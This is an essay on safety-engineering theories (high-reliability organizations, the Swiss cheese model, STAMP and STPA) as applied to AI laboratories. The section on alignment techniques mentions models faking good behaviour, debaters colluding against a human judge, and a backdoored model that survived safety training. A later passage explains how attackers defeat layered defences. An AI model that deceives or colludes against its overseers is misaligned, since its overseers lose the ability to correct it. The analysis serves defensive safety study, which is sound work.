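The Center for AI Safety's story of a fictional company with a weak safety culture shows how little a chief risk officer may achieve. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but signs off when the other executives disagree. A hacker then uses the model against a bank and gets further than anyone had before. The officer asks for a delay, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time, and the officer resigns under an agreement not to criticize the company. Reporting to the board would help only if the directors were willing to overrule the chief executive.

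A more demanding measure is to require affirmative evidence of safety. Before training a new system, a company would have to predict what the system will be able to do, explain how it will monitor and secure the system, and show that its procedures for later decisions are sound. Outside testers are not enough, because they can't find everything the company could. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that new abilities often appear without warning during training. If so, an honest company may be unable to make the required prediction. A regulator who enforced the rule would then stop a lot of training, which may be the right result. But if companies were left to judge their own evidence, they would have a strong reason to exaggerate it.

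*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists work on safety, and notes that researchers publish about fifty papers on AI capabilities for each one on safety. It gives no calculation for the 30 percent figure. The target would force a company to spend substantial money, but managers could reach it by relabelling existing projects as safety work, so it needs to be paired with the measurements that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against safetywashing.

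In the Center for AI Safety's ideal future, companies have very few notable small failures, and this indicates a strong safety culture. That is nearly the opposite of the lesson from research on high-reliability organizations. The two views are compatible if "failures" means actual harm and the company also has many reported near misses. An outsider who sees only the small number of failures cannot tell whether those reports exist.

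### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the HRO researchers' explanation by studying how the US military handled nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the HRO researchers, because the military had strict discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful, and it had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident. However, Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many.

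One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms then rang at other bases in the region. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly and signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Sagan also argued that backups could create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether the Soviets had attacked it. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the base and caused a nuclear explosion,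 commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that discipline and loyalty, which HRO researchers credit with making people reliable, gave units a reason not to report embarrassing incidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, admire the study but doubt that it settles the dispute. The same near misses can be evidence that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well. At Volk Field, for example, the alarm had been wired wrongly, but someone stopped the planes.

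Clean records don't settle it either. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *n* independent trials without an event, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For the Enterprise's million engine settings, that upper limit is three in a million. For sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation, it is 5 percent a year, which would make one almost certain within a century. The carrier's record is therefore far stronger evidence of safety.

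### Inevitable accidents and avoidable catastrophes

Hendrycks and colleagues write that accidents are inevitable, but also that some organizations "successfully avoid catastrophes". Both can be true because an accident can be contained before it becomes a catastrophe, as when a carrier crew damages a plane but keeps the fire from spreading. Resilience is largely the skill of containing accidents.

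The advice to stop accidents from cascading only partly reconciles the two schools, though. Perrow's theory covered how trouble spreads as well as how it starts, and he believed that the operators of a tightly coupled system often could not contain it. The advice also assumes that there is time to respond after an accident, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a leaked model would be nearly impossible to recall. In that case, only preventing the leak would help.

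The introduction to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* credits "luck rather than wisdom" with saving humanity from nuclear annihilation, a pessimistic reading of the near misses. If luck can explain that record, the absence of a catastrophe does not show that an organization knows how to avoid one. This objection does not apply to aircraft carriers, because their crews repeat the same dangerous task hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody can build such a record for a catastrophe that could happen only once, so the best evidence for high-reliability organizations concerns much smaller disasters than the ones in the *Overview*.

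### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues think both schools confuse reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning people nearby. Safety doesn't require reliability either, since a plant that is never built causes no losses but produces nothing. They note that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

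The distinction between reliability and safety matters for AI because a model that reliably follows instructions will also follow instructions from a criminal. But the criticism applies more to the HRO researchers' vocabulary than to the practices they observed. When a sailor halts flight operations, for example, the ship launches planes less reliably but is usually safer.

It also explains part of the disagreement over backups. A second person who checks the landing gear will catch the first person's slip, but if a part is badly designed, a duplicate will probably fail for the same reason. According to Leveson and colleagues, HRO researchers had mostly seen duplication catch individual slips and breakdowns, while Perrow was worried about design flaws.

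Their other main objection is that the organizations in the Berkeley studies were unusually easy cases. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, had written that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years. It was also loosely coupled, because controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep planes far apart. Aircraft carriers could delay or divert planes in peacetime. If these systems had slack and their operators understood them well, their good records do not refute Perrow's argument.

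*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the Space Shuttle as a contrasting example. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank at launch, but they still did not fully understand why. An AI company is more like the Shuttle program than an air traffic control tower, because its staff cannot explain much of what their models do.

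This may understate how much carriers changed. Rochlin and colleagues describe how crews after 1946 had to relearn their work for jets and angled decks, with no manuals and nowhere to practise but at sea. Carrier crews can evidently absorb new technology if they have time, but the researchers saw the risks rise when the navy cut one ship's preparation by only two weeks.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt that most organizations can put safety first. Peacetime crews could cancel a day's flying without much loss, but most organizations have a mission other than safety, and safety is a constraint on it. They found only one clear exception, the navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding and had lost no submarine to a breached hull in 45 years. SUBSAFE's one narrow aim rarely conflicts with the navy's other goals. This casts doubt on the Overview's definition of safety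 culture, under which employees should see safety as an objective rather than a constraint. An AI company exists to build AI, so its managers will have to trade safety against other goals, and it would be more useful to ask how much risk they accept and who can overrule them.

The Berkeley group's choice of cases was also flawed. They looked for organizations with good records and described what they found there. Without a comparison group, they could not tell whether organizations with bad records had the same habits. Roberts concedes that most HRO research still works this way, and that her group studied only parts of larger organizations. On a carrier, for example, they studied flight operations but not weapons handling.

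### Whether AI companies can learn from near misses

A near miss is useful only if somebody recognizes it, reports it, and works out what nearly happened. The lesson also has to remain true long enough to be worth learning. Aircraft carrier crews do well on all of this because they know what a normal landing looks like and landings change little from month to month.

AI companies have a harder time learning from faults and near misses. Their staff may not know what normal behaviour is, as Maas pointed out about opaque systems, and the next model may not share the last one's faults. Executives can also read a near miss as good news. In the Overview's story, after an attack on the bank fails, the risk officer concludes that the safeguards are too weak, while everyone else concludes that they worked. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves, since telling a competitor about a weakness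 is bad for business.

AI companies do have one great advantage in learning from accidents. A company that keeps a copy of its model and a log of what the model did can rerun the same situation thousands of times to see what went wrong, which a navy cannot do with a plane crash. It can also keep the case as a test for later models, which partly makes up for how fast models change. Learning this way depends on companies being willing to investigate, and then to delay a release because of what they find.

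*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on how often outsiders check safety claims. Its pilot study examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share that cite outside checks could be as high as 28 percent. Still, the results suggest that alignment researchers readily admit uncertainty but seldom get others to test their results, whereas an HRO would do both.

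The companies' own records would be better evidence of their safety culture than published papers, which cannot show what happens to an engineer who reports a problem the week before a launch. They would show how many near misses staff reported, how many of those reports delayed a training run or a release, and what happened to the people who made them.

### People and AI as one organization

Dietterich argued that people and AI systems should together form an HRO. He wanted AI systems to monitor their own behaviour for anomalies, combine several different models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors, and pass a problem to the person best qualified to handle it. The US Navy had already adopted HRO practices on its cruisers with Aegis, a partly automated system for defending ships. It did so after one of these cruisers, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing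 everyone aboard.

Dietterich concluded that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also gave 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all its alerts. Dietterich thought a careful police force could cope by having a person check each match. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do that. Asking whether the people using a system can be reliable is more useful than asking how accurate it is, because the same software can be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

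His most ambitious idea was that AI systems should also monitor the people, with the power to halt operations if they detected overconfidence or complacency in a team. The South Wales figures are a reason for caution here too. If dangerous complacency is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly give false alarms, and the team will learn to resent or ignore it. The plan also gives more power to a machine the team is supposed to supervise.

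Halting is not always safe, either. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor on a carrier can stop a landing but cannot order one, and that there is usually little other traffic for the plane to hit. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another plane that is taking off. Pausing a training run is more like stopping a carrier landing, since it costs money but rarely endangers anyone, so a company could safely let its most junior engineer do it. Shutting down a system that a hospital relies on is more like breaking off a landing at a busy airport, and the staff would need to have planned for it.

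## The Swiss cheese model and layered defences

A wrong setting of the landing cables on the Enterprise would go uncorrected only if everyone listening in missed it. The best-known account of how such checks work and fail together is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason admired high-reliability organizations because they expect people to make mistakes. He thought that after an accident, investigators should ask why the defences failed rather than who blundered.

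### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, after he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea as his cat howled to be fed. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how this interest led to the Swiss cheese model. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of putting several protections between a hazard and the people it could harm. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of Swiss cheese.

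Reason (2000), in *Human error*, presented the Swiss cheese model to doctors. Each slice represents a defence, such as an alarm, an anaesthetist or a written procedure, and each hole is a weakness in that defence. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in an American patient-safety glossary, applies the model to surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on scans. Another is a rule that the surgeon signs the correct spot when first meeting the patient. A third is a check in the operating room that the mark matches the records.

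Reason thought the holes had two origins, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects usually don't last long. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. They can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting hole in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. The original decision may not have been a mistake, which is why Reason dropped his earlier term, "latent errors".

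At Chernobyl, the operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Those were active failures, but Reason also blamed the Soviet Union's lack of any culture of reporting mishaps. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even when people swat them, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. Managers can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, but they can seldom predict a particular slip.

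An accident may happen without an active failure. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that the Challenger crew did nothing unsafe. Managers had made the fatal decisions before the launch.

### The layers of an AI laboratory

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model in the Overview as a principle for designing a safer laboratory. They want AI companies to combine different kinds of safety measure, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. They name five layers:

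- **Safety culture** should catch what no tool looks for, as when an engineer is uneasy about a result and says so.
- **Red teaming**, in which people attack a system on purpose, should find dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards before release.
- **Anomaly detection** should pick up unusual behaviour by the system, or unusual patterns of use, while it is running.
- **Information security** should stop intruders and dishonest employees from taking the model or the research behind it.
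- **Transparency** should let people understand a model's inner workings well enough to notice when it reaches a good answer for a bad reason.

These layers do not all protect against the same hazard. A thief who wants to copy a model has to get past the company's information security and perhaps its anomaly detectors, and can then run the model without any of the company's monitoring. Red teaming may have shown how dangerous the model would be if misused, but it does not stop the theft. A company with five layers may therefore have only one or two against a particular hazard, so it needs to count them separately for each hazard.

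The Textbook has a better example, in which four layers protect against one hazard, a new model's unexpected abilities. The developer increases computing power about threefold between training runs, instead of tenfold, so that fewer new abilities appear at once. It then tests for dangerous abilities, releases the model to a few users at a time, and keeps monitoring it after release.

Safety culture is an odd choice for a slice because a bad culture can make holes in all the other slices. If people at a company are afraid to report problems, the red team will probably soften its findings and the staff who watch the anomaly detector will hesitate to raise an alarm. In Reason's terms, a bad culture is a latent condition.

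### Eight design principles

The Textbook also lists defence in depth as one of eight safe design principles. Hendrycks wants engineers to follow these principles from the start, in the AI system and in the organization around it.

| Principle | What it means | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Backups can perform each critical function | Simulated delegates for several moral theories vote on an AI's decision |
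| Separation of duties | Nobody controls the whole system alone | Several specialized models share a task that one general model could do |
| Least privilege | Each agent gets only the access it needs | An AI has no internet connection or administrator rights |
| Fail-safes | The system does little harm when it fails | An AI stops acting when its confidence falls below a set level |
| Antifragility | The system gets stronger after failures | A model keeps learning from its mistakes after release |
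| Negative feedback | Built-in processes counteract dangerous changes | A watchdog program disconnects an AI that is gaining too much power |
| Transparency | Operators know enough to use the system safely | Researchers study how a network reaches its decisions |
| Defence in depth | Engineers use several safety measures, since each has weaknesses | A company both tests a model and monitors it after release |

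Antifragility fits badly with the other seven principles, because a model that keeps learning after its safety tests is no longer the model that passed them. Hendrycks acknowledges the danger and cites Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft took offline after 16 hours. The eight principles do not include loose coupling, which is on the Overview's shorter list and is central to Perrow's theory.

Defences can prevent an accident or limit its harm, and a system needs both kinds. The Titanic had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats for everyone on board. Hendrycks also warns that defences can interact. For example, avoiding other people protects someone from a virus but may weaken the immune system that would have to fight it.

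### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that three layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases, and that their misses are independent. The share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. In the Textbook, Hendrycks similarly suggests that an extra layer often removes about 90 percent of the remaining risk, which he calls adding a "nine of reliability".

The calculation depends on the layers being independent. In a common-cause failure, one condition defeats several defences at once. Suppose that such a condition is present in 2 percent of cases and defeats all three layers, while each layer still misses 10 percent overall. In the other 98 percent of cases, each layer must then miss (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.16 percent. If the layers are independent in those cases, the share that gets through is

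0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205.

The combined failure rate is then about 2.05 percent, roughly twenty times the earlier rate. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind hardly helps, because it fails in the same 2 percent of cases.

| Defences | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 2.05% |
| Four layers with a shared weakness | 2.00% |
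| Three layers with a shared weakness, plus an independent layer that misses half of all cases | 1.03% |

In the bottom row, a layer that misses half of all cases is a better addition than one that misses a tenth, even though it looks far worse on its own, because it still works when the shared condition makes the others fail.

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal a shared weakness, because each layer misses 10 percent of dangerous cases either way. The company has to test them together. Of 1,000 dangerous cases, about one would get through independent layers, and about 20 would get through layers with the shared weakness. This test works only if the condition that exposes the weakness turns up among the test cases as often as it does in real use.

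### Why AI defences may fail together

A company may build its monitor from the same base model as the system it monitors. If the base model fails to detect that a request is dangerous, perhaps because it is in a rare language, the monitor may fail too. Using a different base model helps less if both models were trained on much the same internet text.

The same people may also build all the defences. If one team decides what counts as harmful, writes the tests and designs the filter, none of the three will cover a danger that nobody on the team has thought of. A deadline can shorten every check at once. Both are latent conditions of the kind Reason described.

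Hopkins thinks major accidents usually happen this way. In his view, the barriers that should have been in place were missing for organizational reasons, possibly stemming from only a few causes, and the accidents are not extraordinary coincidences. He accepts that barriers are often not independent and says the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail.

Layered defences are less reliable against an attacker. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. In a hospital, holes line up by chance, but somebody who wants an AI system to help with a crime will look for holes that line up and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 2.05 percent,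 the attacker has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attackers can do better than this because they learn from their failures. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If attackers can see which layer stopped them and can combine tricks that beat different layers, they need about ten attempts per layer on average, or 30 in all, instead of 1,000. Once they find a condition that defeats every layer, they can use it in every attack, even if it arises in only 2 percent of ordinary cases.

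Defenders can hide which layer blocked a request, close the accounts of users who keep probing, and fix a hole after the first successful attack. These measures slow down someone using the company's own service, but are useless against someone who has stolen the model and can practise on a private copy.

### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both now appeal to defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether the techniques for training AI systems to behave well would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, and knew of no earlier work devoted to the question.

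Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the highly rated ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI rates the outputs according to written rules. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor at the task.

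Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly for the supervisor to keep up.
- The model learns early in its development to fake good behaviour.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more broadly.
- Judging an answer turns out to be not much easier than producing one.
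- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to how the techniques train a model. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and all three rely on a person or system to judge its outputs. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model had a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. Three standard methods (human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training) failed to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

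They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it. Debate could expose a model faking good behaviour, but the debaters might collude against the judge. Collusion doesn't affect representation engineering, but a model that had learned early on to deceive might evade it. Of the seven conditions, the only one they clearly think would defeat both methods is a failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations. However, they know of no highly capable general system trained through debate.

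Dung and Mai say researchers should often favour a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. The arithmetic above supports this. Their evidence about particular techniques is weaker, since they did no experiments and call their analysis exploratory. They also seem undecided about iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. They say it may be open to deception and collusion, but later count it among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses.

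Two techniques can share a weakness that rarely matters. If the shared condition in the calculation above arose in 0.02 percent of cases instead of 2 percent, the three layers would let through about 0.12 percent, only slightly more than independent layers would. Dung and Mai give reasons to think that shared conditions exist, but they do not say how common these conditions are.

They also left monitoring and safety testing out of the comparison, although those are much closer to the layers in the Overview. They expect such measures to be useful because monitoring and testing work so differently from training. The analysis is a good reason not to count three similar training methods as three separate layers, but it does not settle whether red teaming and information security would fail together.

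### From leading principle to outdated model

The Overview uses the Swiss cheese model as its main illustration of how technical measures can make an organization safer. In the Textbook, Hendrycks still recommends the model for analysing defences, but he groups it with bow tie diagrams and fault trees as a component failure model, a type he says has fallen out of favour.

Proxy gaming occurs when an AI scores well on a measurable stand-in for its goal without achieving the goal itself. In a bow tie diagram of this risk, proxy gaming is the knot in the middle. Limits on the AI's power go on the left because they make proxy gaming less likely, and better anomaly detection goes on the right because it lets people step in before much harm is done.

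A fault tree shows how causes combine. One fault is enough to stop a pump, but a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat together. An accident in the Swiss cheese model is like the fire, since every defence in its path has to fail. Fault trees are older than the Swiss cheese model but handle shared causes better, because an analyst can add a shared cause as a separate branch that leads to the accident without any other failure.

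Hendrycks objects that all these models account poorly for feedback loops and for accidents in which no part fails, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. They also lead people to look for a single root cause, usually a broken part or a human error, and to ask what happened rather than why. People then overlook diffuse conditions, such as a poor safety culture.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classifies Reason's Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, alongside the domino model that H. W. Heinrich proposed in the 1930s. Heinrich's five dominoes ran from a worker's ancestry and social environment to an injury, each knocking over the next. Leveson has called the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model and has criticised it for assuming that barriers are independent.

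Hopkins replies that this confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. A falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, but a hole in one slice is not enough to cause an accident, because the next slice will normally stop it. Each failure is necessary, in that the accident would not have happened without it, and there are always several. On this reading, nobody who uses the model properly would look for a single root cause.

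Hendrycks's complaint about diffuse conditions is also unfair to Reason, whose latent conditions include time pressure, understaffing and decisions by top managers. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety*, say his theory concerns barriers at four levels of a sociotechnical system. Hendrycks contrasts the "sharp end" of a system, where particular events happen, with the "blunt end", where broader conditions arise, and recommends paying attention to the blunt end. Reason gave the same advice in his 2000 article, where he used "sharp end" for the nurses and surgeons whom managers blame too readily.

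However, the criticism is fair to the version of the model that CAIS uses. The Textbook's explanation of the Swiss cheese model covers slices and holes, but neither it nor the Overview's explanation covers active failures or latent conditions, which leaves only a row of barriers. Many people seem to learn the model in this reduced form. Larouzee and Le Coze report that when Perneger surveyed health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes.

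Some of the objections apply to Reason's full model as well. The Mars lander had no defence against the mistake in its design, so even if the flaw counts as a latent condition, the model has no slice in which to place the hole. The drawing also has no feedback. Reason tried to add some in a 1995 version, with double-headed arrows between the parts of the organization, and described an accident as a loss of control. This is close to Leveson's theory, STAMP, which explains accidents as failures of control. Reason soon abandoned the 1995 drawing, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work on his model that used it.

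Feedback matters because a new defence can weaken the old ones. Hendrycks points out that a careful operator may become less careful if they believe a machine has taken over part of the job. Suppose a company has three independent layers of defence that each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases. It adds a fourth independent layer, but everyone relaxes so much that each of the four now misses 20 percent. The share of dangerous cases that gets through every layer rises from 0.1 to 0.16 percent, so the company is less safe than before. Someone looking only at the Swiss cheese picture would not expect this.

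The two books probably differ more because of their purposes than because of a change of mind. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already criticized the search for root causes in 2022, a year before the Overview. The Overview gives a general audience a rule for building defences, while the Textbook also assesses how well the model explains accidents. A company can sensibly follow the rule even if it doubts the model's explanation of accidents.

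Reason wrote with two colleagues in 2006 that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and that he had never intended it to be that kind of scientific model. He valued it for its practical usefulness. An AI company can use it as a reminder to have more than one defence, but the company still has to find out how often its defences fail together.

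## Systems-theoretic safety: accidents as failures of control

The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every part worked as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory to explain accidents like this. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces her interest to the first week of a job in a computer science department, when an aerospace engineer phoned about the software in a torpedo.

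By about 2000 she was discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She blamed the old assumption that accidents come from failed parts and can therefore be prevented with reliable parts or good backups. She thought this had been true of fairly simple electromechanical machines but was false for systems that combine software, operators and managers. New technology was also reaching the market in two or three years instead of thirty, which left less time to learn from experience.

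### Constraints, controllers and feedback

Leveson called her theory STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact, so engineers cannot assess it by examining the parts one at a time. An engineer can test on a bench whether a leg sensor reliably detects a jolt, but the sensor's safety depends on what the software does with the signal and when the legs unfold.

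Engineers who use STAMP therefore write down constraints on the behaviour of the whole system. One constraint for the lander would be that the thrusters must keep firing until the craft is on the ground. An accident happens when nothing enforces such a constraint well enough. Leveson uses "control" for anything that enforces a constraint, including a program, an operator, a plug that fits only one socket, a law, or a habit of reporting problems.

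Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process works and what state it is in. The lander's software could switch off the thrusters and receive signals from the legs, but its model of the descent was wrong because it treated any signal from the legs as a landing. Leveson thinks many accidents come from this kind of mismatch between the controller's model and the process. At Three Mile Island, the misleading panel light gave the operators a wrong model of the relief valve.

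Controllers form a hierarchy. A legislature passes laws, a regulator turns them into rules, executives set budgets, managers plan the work, and operators run the machine. Each level constrains the one below it and relies on reports from below to learn whether the constraints hold. A regulator who sees a company's safety policy but never its incident reports can't tell whether the policy is working, much like the operators who could see the command sent to the valve but not the valve's actual position.

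An AI accident can also happen without a broken part. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Federal investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognize a lorry in that position, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe draws two constraints from this, neither of which requires a more reliable part. The car should prevent long periods of inattention, and it should rely on its cameras only where a mistake by the vision system cannot cause a crash.

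### Rasmussen's layers and the AcciMap

Leveson built on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had also treated safety as a problem of control. In the Textbook, Hendrycks summarizes Rasmussen's scheme as six levels: government, regulators, the company, management, frontline workers, and the work itself. Rasmussen wanted people at every level to know the boundaries of safe operation, partly because he thought organizations tend to migrate towards those boundaries under pressure to save money.

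His levels are the rows of a diagram called an AcciMap. After an accident, the investigator places each decision or condition on the level where it arose and draws lines from it to whatever it influenced. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most newspapers focused on the driver. Federal investigators named her conduct as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and failure to counter the complacency that automation encourages.

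On an AcciMap, the collision goes at the bottom, the driver's phone use one level up, the weak oversight above that, and the poor risk assessment at the company level. The top two levels would hold the rules for testing such cars on public roads. If an investigator leaves those levels empty, readers can see the gap and ask why.

The lines also show shared causes, such as a single budget cut that may lead to worse training, fewer inspections and a broken alarm. However, an AcciMap mostly records what influenced what, so it may show that a manager made a bad decision without showing which information would have led to a better one. Analysts using STAMP look for that information at every level.

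### The argument against root causes

Where an investigator stops when tracing the causes of an accident is partly a matter of choice. In 1995, an airliner approaching Cali in Colombia received clearance to fly towards a waypoint called Rozo, which the crew's paper chart marked with an R. One of the pilots entered R into the flight computer, which brought up a list of waypoints that did not include Rozo. The pilot selected the first one, and the plane turned and hit a mountain.

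The accident report blamed the pilots, in part for not going back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Leveson objected that the computer and the chart used different naming conventions, which the pilots could do nothing about. In later litigation, the software's supplier bore 17 percent of the liability.

She thinks investigators tend to stop at the first person who did something unexpected. Another report she criticizes dealt with workers who took 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm. The investigators found no clear reason for the delay, except that earlier alarms had come from minor leaks. Those earlier alarms were the reason, because the workers had learned from them that alarms could wait. Telling the workers to respond faster would not have stopped the minor alarms, so they would have kept learning the same lesson.

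Sometimes a failure has no starting point. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, the arrests become training data, and the software sends police back to the same neighbourhoods. The bias comes from the whole loop, so a developer who checks only the program may not find it.

Finding a root cause is still useful. A small software change could have saved the lander, and when OpenAI's researchers flipped the sign of a reward, the obvious first step was to flip it back. But an investigation that ends there is incomplete, because correcting the sign prevents one accident without explaining why nobody was watching the run overnight.

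Rejecting root causes also carries a risk, because if everything contributed to an accident, executives can blame "the system" and escape responsibility. Dobbe replies that system safety has helped organizations structure individual accountability. He cites Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, who advises organizations to decide in advance who will judge a risky act, how they will do so, and how staff can appeal. This is a good way to protect a worker who reports a mistake, but it seems less adequate for an executive who understood a warning and overruled it to save money.

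### How STPA works

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, turns the theory into a procedure that engineers can use before anything goes wrong. It has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which commands, and with what feedback.
3. They go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe.
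4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

In STPA, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than in the Textbook's shark example. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Analysts choose states that the designers can do something about. A beach owner does not control the shark, so the hazard is "swimmers are in the water within reach of a shark". Inverting the hazard gives a constraint that swimmers must stay out of a shark's reach.

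A command can be unsafe in four ways. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island shows all of them.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | Cooling does not start when the reactor is losing water |
| Somebody gives the command when it does harm | Operators pump water into a system that is already full and lose control of the pressure |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Cooling starts after the core has overheated |
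| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Operators cut back the cooling while water is still escaping |

In 1979, the operators cut back the cooling, as the last row describes, because they feared what the second row describes. An analyst who reached the last row before the accident would have had to ask why trained people might do this. One answer is that they might think there was too much water, and the analyst would then have to ask how they would know.

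The procedure takes time, but possibly less than its reputation suggests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that Google could have corrected in time to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done earlier. This is Google's account of its own trial, and it concerns service disruptions rather than deaths.

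### What CAIS took from Leveson

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika adapted a simplified control diagram from Leveson and drew on her view that safety is an emergent property. They also listed factors that affect safety indirectly, including safety culture, the cost of safety features, the safety team's resources, inspection and maintenance, the quality of leaders' judgement, what the field rewards, pressure to produce or compete, social pressure, and regulation. They quoted Leveson's opinion that safety culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

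The list supports the case for research on indirect causes, but it is a much looser test than an STPA, since almost any researcher can claim that a project will improve a culture or lower a cost. An analyst using STPA has to name the constraint that the project would help enforce, the person or program that would enforce it, and the information they would need. Some projects that fit the list would not meet these requirements.

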